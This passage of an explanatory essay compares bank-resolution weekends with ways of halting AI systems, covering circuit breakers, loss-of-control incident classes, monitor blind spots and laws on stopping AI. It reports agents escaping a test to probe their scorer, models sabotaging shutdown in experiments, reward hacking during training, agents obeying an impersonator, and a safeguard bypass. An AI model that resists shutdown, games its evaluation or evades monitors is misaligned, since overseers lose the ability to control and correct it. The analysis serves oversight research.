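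Data protection law has worked faster. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked the service there the next day and restored it four weeks later. The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule that delegates this power to the president in urgent cases. Such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting. The order covered only personal data in one country, however, and ChatGPT kept running everywhere else.

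China's rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. US federal law has no equivalent power written for AI. A 1934 communications law allows the president to close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but no court has decided whether that covers a data centre running an AI model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. Researchers have since drafted protocols that would set the triggers for such shutdowns in advance.

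The people who can stop an AI service within minutes work for the company that runs it or the cloud provider that hosts it. A government order would still have to go through them. Even the company may need days to stop everything, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

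## Using weekends and market closures to gain time in bank failures

Banks lend money for years at a time but promise to repay depositors on demand, so no bank could repay all its depositors at once. If enough of them fear that a bank will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Officials facing such a run need time to value the bank's assets, find a buyer and arrange guarantees. They have usually had that time on weekends, when branches, markets and the main payment systems close without anyone ordering it. For most of the year, the gap between the close of New York's stock market on Friday and the opening of Tokyo's on Monday is 52 hours.

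Regulators call managing a failed bank "resolution". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators and central banks, notes in *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024) that resolutions often begin at the close of business on Friday to gain time over the weekend.

### The steps of a resolution weekend

The details vary by country, but the work usually goes roughly in this order.

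1. Before the weekend, supervisors conclude that the bank probably cannot open on Monday, and they quietly sound out buyers.
2. On Friday evening the authorities take control of the bank. In the United States, the regulator that licensed the bank closes it and hands it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).
3. Staff fix the accounts at Friday's closing balances and work out how much of the deposits the insurance covers.
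4. On Saturday possible buyers examine the loans and make offers.
5. The authorities compare the offers with the alternatives. They can run the bank themselves for a while as a "bridge bank", turn its bonds into new shares to rebuild its capital (a "bail-in"), or pay the insured depositors and liquidate the rest.
6. On Sunday ministers and central bankers approve any loans or guarantees, and lawyers finish the contracts.
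7. The authorities warn their foreign counterparts and announce the result before Asian markets open.
8. On Monday the bank opens under a new owner or new managers.

### Lehman Brothers, 12–15 September 2008

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank with more than $600 billion of assets, many of them in property, and by September 2008 other firms were refusing to lend to it. At about 18:00 on Friday 12 September, US officials gathered the heads of the largest Wall Street firms at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told them the government would not pay for a rescue. Teams of bankers spent Saturday valuing Lehman's property assets. Bank of America, one of Lehman's two possible buyers, agreed that weekend to buy Merrill Lynch instead.

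The other possible buyer was the British bank Barclays. By Sunday morning rival firms had provisionally agreed to finance the assets that Barclays did not want. But somebody had to guarantee Lehman's trades from Monday until the sale was complete, or nobody would deal with Lehman. Barclays needed its shareholders' approval to give that guarantee, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at about 1:45 on Monday morning.

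In two days the bankers had valued the assets and shared out the losses, as the weekend was meant to allow. They had no time left to solve a legal problem that nobody had dealt with beforehand. A shareholder vote would have taken weeks, so a second weekend would not have helped. US officials have since said they had no legal power to lend Lehman what it needed because it lacked enough good collateral, but the economist Laurence Ball argues that its collateral would have been sufficient.

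Lehman had also made few preparations for bankruptcy while it hoped for a sale. Alvarez & Marsal, the firm that wound it up, estimated that the unplanned filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their cash, mostly in accounts far above the insurance limit. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The times below come mainly from the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

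| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| Thursday 9 March | Its share price falls 60 percent and depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| Friday 10 March | California's regulator closes SVB; its British subsidiary loses about 30 percent of its deposits in five to six hours |
| Sunday 12 March | New York's regulator closes Signature Bank; the government guarantees all deposits at both US banks |
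| Monday 13 March | Both US banks open as bridge banks; HSBC buys the British subsidiary for £1 |

On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion from SVB in ten hours, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog to report in October on how social media fuels bank* (2024). In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve compares this with Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB's customers withdrew about 35 times as much per day. Its managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion more on Friday, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of deposits.

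The regulator therefore could not wait for the weekend and closed SVB during business hours on Friday, which stopped the run. The FDIC had no time to look for a buyer, so it announced that insured depositors would get their money and that uninsured depositors would get part of theirs within a week and a certificate for the rest.

Officials used the weekend to reverse that decision. Customers of other banks had begun to move their deposits, and officials feared more runs on Monday. By law, they could guarantee every deposit only if two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, agreed that the cheapest solution would do serious economic damage. They reached that agreement by Sunday evening. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their bonds rather than their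 lower market value. The FDIC later put the cost of protecting SVB's uninsured depositors at $14.2 billion, which it recovers from other banks.

The bridge banks gave the FDIC more time to find buyers. It sold most of Signature's deposits and some of its loans after one week, and SVB's deposits and loans after two.

The Bank of England announced on Friday that it intended to put SVB's UK subsidiary into insolvency. The announcement attracted buyers, and the Bank prepared for a sale and an insolvency at the same time. It finished in under 72 hours with little planning specific to SVB, because it had documents ready for every type of resolution and could hand them to staff who had never dealt with the firm.

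### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse, one of the largest banks in Switzerland, had lost deposits in October 2022 amid rumours on social media. Customers began withdrawing again in the days after SVB failed. On Wednesday 15 March 2023 the bank asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency help and activated central bank loans totalling 50 billion francs. The run continued, and digital banking let customers withdraw at weekends too.

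The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had been preparing since the previous summer. It had valued Credit Suisse twice and cut the time it would need to carry out a resolution from between seven and ten days to five. On the morning of Saturday 18 March, the main foreign authorities received near-final documents for a bail-in. According to the Financial Stability Board, the bail-in would have let Credit Suisse reopen on Monday with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require.

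The Swiss government preferred a sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, the country's other large bank, and announced it on Sunday 19 March 2023. UBS agreed to pay 3 billion francs in its own shares. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered two new loan facilities of up to 100 billion francs each.

The Swiss cabinet used an emergency decree to take away the right of UBS and Credit Suisse shareholders to vote on the merger. The need for a shareholder vote at Barclays had stopped the rescue of Lehman, and the cabinet removed the same obstacle in one day. Both boards agreed to the deal, so the government overrode only the shareholders. No supervisor has a standing power to override a buyer's shareholders, and international standards do not require one, so a country that wanted to do this again would probably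 need another decree.

The Financial Stability Board accepts that the merger calmed the markets but asks why Switzerland did not use the resolution plan it had prepared. Swiss officials feared that imposing losses on more than 50 billion francs of bonds would spread the panic. The Board interviewed representatives of 13 large global investors, who had mostly expected such a bail-in and thought the bank's troubles were specific to it. But the interviews took place four months later, when the panic was over, and investors with money at stake that weekend might have been less calm.

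### What a Sunday deadline does to the terms

A buyer who knows that the seller must sign before Asian markets open can offer very little. UBS paid about 0.76 francs a share for Credit Suisse, which had closed at 1.86 the previous Friday, and later booked an accounting gain of almost $29 billion. HSBC booked about $1.5 billion on SVB's British business. But First Citizens, which bought the main part of SVB after two weeks under the FDIC, booked almost $10 billion. Buyers of failed banks expect a discount for undiscovered losses, and the extra time did not remove it. The deadline probably lowers the price, but we can't tell from these gains by how much.

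Mistakes in the contracts are easier to trace to haste. On a Sunday in March 2008, JPMorgan agreed to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns for $2 a share. It raised the price to $10 eight days later, partly because the hurried contract could have left JPMorgan guaranteeing Bear's trades even if Bear's shareholders rejected the sale.

Haste can also produce terms that courts or parliaments later reject. Under the Swiss deal, FINMA cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received UBS shares. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that the cancellation lacked a sufficient legal basis. FINMA said it would appeal. In Cyprus, finance ministers agreed early on a Saturday in March 2013 to tax all bank deposits, including insured ones. Parliament rejected the plan on Tuesday, and the government kept the banks closed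 for more than a week longer while it negotiated another.

The deadline helps banks agree on a rescue. Each bank would like the others to pay for it, and without a fixed end they could argue for weeks while depositors left. Lehman's rivals agreed within two days to share losses, though they would gladly have taken its customers.

### Why the pause is shrinking

Fast runs can drain a bank of cash before the weekend. The Financial Stability Board surveyed more than 70 banks that had suffered runs, mostly since the late 1990s. In the older runs, the median bank lost 1 percent of its deposits a day. In the 2022 and 2023 runs, the median was 7 percent a day, and SVB, its British subsidiary and Signature each lost between 20 and 30 percent in one day.

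Take a bank that can pay out 20 percent of its deposits before it runs out of cash.

| Outflow per business day | Time until the cash runs out | The bank reaches a weekend if the run starts on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 20 days | Any day |
| 7 percent | Just under 3 days | Thursday or Friday |
| 25 percent | Less than 1 day | No day |

The Board's member countries chose which runs to report and relied mostly on public information, so a run that a bank survived without public notice may be missing. Even so, the Board now advises authorities to revisit the assumption that they can start a resolution on a weekend.

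Technology alone may not explain the speed of the 2023 bank runs. Large companies have been able to withdraw money electronically since the late 1970s, and large depositors drove the 2023 runs. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were technology firms and their investors, who knew one another and were exchanging advice online. Most also had accounts at other banks ready to receive the money, and Silicon Valley Bank set no daily limit on withdrawals. A bank with the same apps but a million unconnected customers might have lost its deposits far more slowly.

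Payments that once had to wait until Monday can now be made over the weekend. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments at any hour of any day. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve raised the limit for each payment on FedNow, its instant payment service, from $1 million to $10 million. If its bank allows payments that large, a company with $50 million in an account could move all of it on a Saturday in five payments.

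The Federal Reserve also plans to run Fedwire, its system for large payments, from Sunday to Friday. PYMNTS's *CFOs Confront Real-Time Money Movement as Weekends Go Live* puts the average Fedwire payment at $5.4 million, and payments cannot be recalled once sent. The system now closes from 19:00 on Friday to 21:00 on Sunday, New York time. If the daily hours stay the same, the weekly closure would shrink from 50 hours to 26.

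Some markets already trade all weekend. Late on the Friday SVB failed, the company behind USDC, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar, disclosed that SVB held $3.3 billion of the token's reserves. Holders sold while officials were still deciding what to do, and the token fell below 90 cents on Saturday. It recovered after Sunday's guarantee.

PYMNTS's *24/7 Money Means Treasury Needs to Figure Out Its Weekend Plans* points out that weekend payments also require companies to decide who may move money when nobody is at work. They could let software do it. The Financial Stability Board warns that AI could speed up runs by moving corporate deposits semi-automatically in response to news or social media. If many companies used similar software, they might all withdraw their deposits from a bank in the same minute.

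Round-the-clock payments would also help rescuers, because a central bank could lend to a failing bank on a Sunday and the bank could pay worried customers at once, which might calm them. This works only if the loan is ready before customers start to worry.

### Closing the banks deliberately

Governments can order a pause when no weekend or holiday is available. President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States in the early hours of Monday 6 March 1933. Congress passed an emergency banking law on Thursday, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on Sunday, and banks that examiners judged sound began to reopen the next day. By the end of the month people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn in the panic.

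Three weeks before Roosevelt closed the country's banks, Michigan's governor closed those in his state, and depositors elsewhere rushed to withdraw money in case their own governor did the same. Share traders can behave similarly when they expect a trading halt, which is called the magnet effect. Roosevelt's closure covered the whole country, so it could not set off runs in other states, and it ended with a promise of support for the banks that reopened. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day, but did not lift its last capital controls until 2019.

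US money market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts, had a smaller version of the same problem. From 2016 some funds could suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets dropped below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to that threshold. The SEC abolished the power in 2023.

Closing a bank soon causes harm, because its customers cannot pay wages or suppliers. Lawmakers have therefore created narrower pauses, called stays. When a US bank fails, firms that hold derivatives contracts with it may not use the failure as grounds to cancel them until 17:00 on the next business day. The FDIC can use that time to move the contracts to a buyer or a bridge bank. Lehman's bankruptcy included no such stay, and most of its trading partners soon cancelled their contracts. European Union authorities can suspend a failing bank's payments,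 including withdrawals, until no later than midnight at the end of the next business day, which extends a weekend by one day.

### Arranging the money beforehand

A bank that can borrow quickly may not need a pause. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it did not have the right collateral in place when the run began. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but could have made its failure more orderly.

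Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in 2016 that banks should lodge enough collateral with the central bank to cover all the money that could leave at short notice. The central bank would value the collateral in advance, at a discount. Suppose a bank owes $100 billion to depositors and short-term lenders. It holds $10 billion in cash, $40 billion in government bonds that the central bank would lend against at 95 percent of their value, and $60 billion in loans accepted at 60 percent. It could raise

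10 + 0.95 × 40 + 0.60 × 60 = $84 billion

King's rule would require the bank to replace $16 billion of its short-term funding with more stable funding, or to hold safer assets. Valuing the loans, the slow part of a resolution weekend, would then be done on an ordinary weekday.

The European Systemic Risk Board (2024), which monitors financial risks in the European Union, points out that holding more liquid assets lowers a bank's income and may leave it less able to build up capital against losses. A loan cannot rescue a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts. The Financial Stability Board concludes that in a few recent cases, no amount of liquid assets would have prevented failure. In 2026 it planned to review how its members arrange public funding for banks in resolution.

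### Whether a running AI system ever closes

A weekend closure stops withdrawals from a failing bank while officials keep working. AI services don't close, and most of an AI company's staff go home for the weekend while the agents keep working, so the company takes longer to respond. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the alert that finally led OpenAI to act came early on a Sunday.

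AI systems have a few natural breaks. An agent's run eventually ends, which helped to slow the attack on Hugging Face. Access keys can expire, which forces an agent to obtain new ones. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can stop a run and later resume it from the last copy with little loss. Bank weekends work because all the banks close together and their customers expect it, whereas these breaks don't come at the same moment for every agent or company. An agent that has copied a password to another server may also be unaffected when its own run ends.

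Companies could still use the calendar to their advantage, as the bankers did, by starting their riskiest tests on a Monday morning. If agents misbehaved within the first few days, as they did in July, the people with authority to stop them would be at work.

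## Automatic halts and pre-set responses for AI systems

Starting risky tests on a Monday means the right people are at work, but it does not help them respond faster. For harm that spreads within minutes, researchers have proposed automatic halts that software would carry out under rules people set beforehand. The proposals borrow from stock exchanges, power grids and software operations, and they have some of the same problems, such as halts triggered by false alarms and disputes over who may restart the halted systems.

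### Slowing a market of agents in steps

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) plans for a future in which AI agents from many companies hire one another and trade services. It warns that such a network could acquire abilities that no single agent has, and that people might not notice at first. It proposes keeping this trade inside a controlled market, where agents reach the internet, banks and other outside systems only through gateways that the operators monitor.

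Circuit breakers in this market would respond to signs of trouble such as:

- a rapid increase in transactions between agents
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources
- a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools

Software would respond in steps, first by charging the fastest agents more per transaction or limiting how often they can call other services. It could then extend these limits to a whole section of the market and, in the most severe cases, pause all non-essential activity. Any halt would automatically alert analysts, and full operation would resume once they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Separate controls would quarantine agents whose abilities had suddenly grown and, in an emergency, disable dangerous tools such as those that let agents modify themselves.

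The proposal lists triggers but sets no values for them, and good values would be hard to find. US stock exchanges changed their market-wide thresholds three times despite having decades of price records, which large markets of AI agents lack. A pause would also stop only the agents inside the market, much as the NYSE's slow-downs in 2010 could not hold back orders on other exchanges. Tomašev and colleagues accept that every gateway makes the agents more useful but also lets harm spread outside the market.

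### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers incidents in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. He divides them by cause into accidents and adversarial incidents. In an accident, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, and disconnecting them ends the problem. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents because they act automatically and people can reset them quickly. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it, and may adapt to each measure or leave hidden copies that restart when the restrictions end. He therefore wants officials to authorise increasingly severe measures one at a time, and to keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

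| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data centre affected | Automatic kill switches, rate limits, approval checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
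| Class 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

The scheme depends on knowing which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of their test, but they seem mainly to have been looking for clues about its scorer. Responders in the first hour could not have known whether they faced a runaway group of agents or an adversary. That knowledge is needed for a restart but not for an automatic halt, so the people in charge could trip the breaker in either case and diagnose the incident when they decide whether to reset it.

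### Reversible actions at machine speed

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a similar idea to computer security. An accountable person approves in advance a set of actions, which Ghanem calls an envelope, that software may take without asking. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. For example, software could block a suspicious source of traffic if the block expires automatically, but it could disconnect a live server without further approval only if the organisation had tested a way to restore it automatically.

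Besides reversibility, Ghanem considers how much harm a mistake would do, whether people have time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the information behind the decision. People would always decide whether to change the envelope or retrain the model that detects attacks, since an attacker may have planted false examples in the new training data.

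Ghanem doubts that one AI model can be trusted to check another of the same family, because the two may have the same blind spots. He proposes a ratio to measure this:

ρ = share of the agent's own harmful actions that the monitor misses ÷ share of independently planted harmful actions that it misses

If a monitor misses 5 percent of the harmful actions that testers plant but 20 percent of those the agent comes up with itself, the ratio ρ is 4, and a company that relied on the tests would have four times as many undetected incidents as it expected. Studies of AI-written programs and of models that judge other models suggest that AI models make overlapping errors, but Ghanem reports no experiment and presents the wider claim as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is still a good reason to trigger halts with simple counts, such as the number of outside connections, where they are available.

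### Regulating the stop instead of the supervisor

Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* that lawmakers treat stopping an AI system as a matter of building a button, while scholars of human oversight have focused on the person supervising it. Supervisors may take the blame for a machine they could not control, and some of the safest stops involve no person at all. Perez wants the law to specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

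Perez had two language models from rival companies classify reports in a public database of AI incidents to find out what had stopped harmful AI systems in practice. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis. In 632 of those 972, a stop was conceivable, but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For systems that acted autonomously, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases.

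These figures are very uncertain. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably omits many harms that a quick stop prevented. Perez also counted harms from fake images and similar content as legal gaps, although nobody can reliably screen such content before publication. Of the 30 autonomous systems without a technical stop, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about software agents, which matter most here.

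### Which halts should wait for a person

The main argument for human approval is that some halts are themselves disasters. A Class 2 shutdown could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher, who otherwise favours circuit breakers, thinks they generally don't suit this class because of the damage a false trip would do. Ghanem wants a person to approve any grave or irreversible action, and to form a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. If there is no time for that, Ghanem would bar the software from taking the action, which means accepting whatever harm follows from waiting.

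However, people with clear authority often fail to use it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach becomes unstable, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time, according to figures Perez cites. Requiring human approval for a halt adds another point where people may hesitate.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the harm a halt would do is considered separately from the seriousness of the incident. Software can stop a test run without permission because stopping it does little harm, even when the agents in it might be extremely dangerous. Cutting power to a region does great harm whatever the reason, so a person should decide. Gruetzemacher allows one exception, suggesting that breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful when an incident has left people unable to act. This resembles Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear authority and has the same weakness,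 since an ordinary communications failure can look like the emergency.

Governments can prepare for the decisions that have to stay with people, so that those decisions take less time. Gruetzemacher cites two 2025 plans from RAND, a US research organisation. One focuses on preparing organisations to respond together, and the other on the institutions and rules they would need. Chatham House favours drafting international agreements before a crisis, which would leave less to negotiate during one.

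### Five conditions for an automatic halt

An automatic halt needs a measurable trigger, a point from which the activity can be stopped, a safe state, and someone with authority to reset the halt. The harm from false trips must also be tolerable.

The best triggers are events that should never happen. If a test is supposed to be offline, any outside connection is enough to stop it, and software can detect one without interpreting the agents' goals. Harm that builds up through steps that each look reasonable is harder to measure. In one laboratory study that Perez describes, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of these gradual violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. Agents may be less predictable outside the laboratory, and a capable one could tamper with the records the trigger depends on.

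Perez lists six points from which an agent can be stopped, and different companies usually control them. The choice of where to stop an agent is therefore less obvious than it would be with a single switch.

| Where the halt acts | What it may fail to stop | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The agent's connections to tools | Attempts to use another tool or route | Company using the agent |
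| The server running the agent's program | A copy of the program started elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The program and the requests it has already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Use of chips already bought, since export controls cover only sales | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Effects on other systems; the cut may also damage the logs | Electricity company or data centre |

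None of these halts should depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez cites experiments with 13 models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97 percent of runs, even when told to allow shutdown. The situations were artificial, and resistance was much rarer in more realistic ones. A model can only output a request for an action, which an ordinary program has to carry out. Cancelling that program's credentials therefore works even if the model resists, provided that the agent has not obtained others.

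Agents in a test run can safely just stop, but an agent halted halfway through moving money or medical records may leave them in a worse condition than if it had finished. Chemical plants face the same difficulty. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can release the pressure or heat that operators are trying to contain, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. Tomašev and colleagues want operators of AI systems to track every task an agent has passed to other agents, so that a halt can reach those too. The EU AI Act requires that users can bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define that state.

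Few proposals say who may order a reset. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a limited safe mode until people check them. Perez found no law that names the person who may approve a return to service or the evidence they need. One idea is to require a licence for the processors that someone must renew regularly, so that they stop unless a person decides otherwise. This avoids a reset that nobody has thought about, but it gives great power to whoever renews the licence.

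The five conditions favour small halts over large ones:

| Halt | Trigger | Stopping point | Safe state | Reset | Cost of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an offline test run | Clear | One company's servers | Yes | Developer | Low |
| Cancel one agent's credentials | Often clear | Fails if the agent has others | Depends on the task | Agent's owner | Low to moderate |
| Slow a market of agents | Thresholds unknown | Agents inside the market only | Usually | Market operator | Moderate |
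| Suspend a public AI service | Often disputed | Provider's servers | Not if hospitals rely on it | Often unclear | High |
| Shut down networks or power | None agreed | Many companies and countries | No | Governments | Catastrophic |

### How likely an incident has to be

Suppose a halt costs C whether or not the alarm is real, because customers lose the service either way, and prevents a loss L if it is real. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Halting costs C, and carrying on costs p·L on average, so halting is cheaper when

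p·L > C, or p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 50, the software should halt whenever the probability is above 2 percent. The earlier rule for acting without approval, p > C/(C + H), counted C only when the alarm was false. With H at 50 it gives 1.96 percent, so the two rules nearly agree when C is small compared with the harm. The halt's effectiveness matters more, since the threshold rises to 4 percent if the halt comes so late that it prevents only half the loss.

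Nobody knows L in advance. If nine incidents in ten would each cause a loss of 10 and the tenth a loss of 410, the average loss is 50 and the threshold is still 2 percent. A company that planned for the typical incident would use 10 and let the agents run until the probability reached 10 percent. But the loss in the rare case is a guess. If it were 110, the average would be 20 and the threshold 5 percent. If it were 1,010, the average would be 110 and the threshold 0.9 percent. Including the end of civilisation as a possible loss would put the threshold so close to zero that every alarm would stop the system.

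A less disruptive first step makes the choice less sensitive to these guesses. Suppose slowing the agents causes a loss of 0.05 and prevents 30 of the 50. It is then worthwhile above a probability of 0.17 percent. Going on to a full pause adds a loss of 0.95 and prevents the other 20, so it is worthwhile only above 4.75 percent. With this first step, the software acts on much weaker evidence but pauses everything less often, which is a strong argument for the tiers that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

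Now consider repeated false trips. If every alarm has a 2 percent chance of being real, the breaker trips falsely 49 times for each real incident, and the 50 halts together cost exactly as much as the loss they prevent. This assumes that the breaker is still on when the real incident comes. Suppose instead that each false trip brings a 1 percent chance that someone will switch the breaker off for good, and that a working breaker will prevent losses worth 100 in future. A false trip then costs an extra 1, and the rule becomes

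p·50 > 1 + (1 − p)·1

which gives a threshold of about 3.9 percent, almost twice the original.

False trips should also lower the estimate of p. If a company expects one alarm in 20 to be real and gives that guess as much weight as 20 past alarms, 30 false trips in a row should lower its estimate to one in 50, or 2 percent. One more false trip would take the estimate below the original threshold, and the company would need a better trigger.

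### Tripping a breaker on purpose

An attacker could deliberately cause those 30 false alarms, wait for the company to relax the trigger, and then begin the real attack. Other attackers might want the halt itself. If 100,000 extra transactions would pause a whole market of agents, and each costs a tenth of a cent, a competitor could stop everyone's business for $100. Raising the fee tenfold would increase that to only $1,000. Halting only the agents that caused the surge would work better, because the attacker would mainly stop their own agents. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents carry an identity tied to a legal owner and put down a deposit before risky tasks. An owner who tripped breakers on purpose could lose the deposit.

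Some attackers could skip the trigger and impersonate the person in charge. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent obeyed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. Perez wants a separate system, which the agent cannot influence, to check who sent a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

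Attackers can also target the breaker itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised breaker disconnect the system by default. This is the right default against an attacker who wants the system to keep running, but it gives a saboteur an easy way to stop it. Which danger is greater depends on the system, and a hospital's AI service may need to stay connected by default, unlike a test of hacking agents.

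Agents may have their own reasons to interfere with halts. Theoretical work that Perez cites shows that some learning systems could learn to avoid interruptions and others to seek them, depending on how training rewards them. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding monitoring details from the agents in the market. Secret thresholds would make halts harder to trigger deliberately and might also prevent a magnet effect, since agents could not rush to finish before a halt they did not expect. But owners could not plan for halts, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the thresholds were sensible.

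Precautions against misuse of an emergency stop can also keep people from using it in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a passenger. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, near Boston, people walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he later died. The Boston area's transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

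### What developers and governments had adopted by October 2026

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for a stop. Only three of them, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it runs, and all three leave a person to decide when. The EU requires companies to build a way to halt high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets authorities require a suspension after a serious incident.

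Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but it has not passed. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order such steps after certain defined incidents. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The developer would also have to preserve the model and its records. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for a restart. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and does not mention halting a system.

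Company policies mostly concern the decision to build or release a model. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe when to delay development or withhold a release, but not how to halt a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer to covering this, since it calls for developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every user.

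Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in 2026. Anthropic rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In April it froze some of its training environments. It did not disclose either decision until August. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. Development continued. OpenAI acted on a possibility, as the threshold rule recommends when a partial pause would cause little disruption. But a company can spend days considering test results, so these pauses are weak evidence that it could order one during a fast incident.

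In the July incident, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping its runs and ten days to finish. An automatic rule against outside connections could have stopped those runs when the agents first got online.

The shortest deadline came from the US government, which on 12 June ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was a response to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic disputed this reason because it considered the method narrow and already known. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and Fable was available worldwide again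 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.
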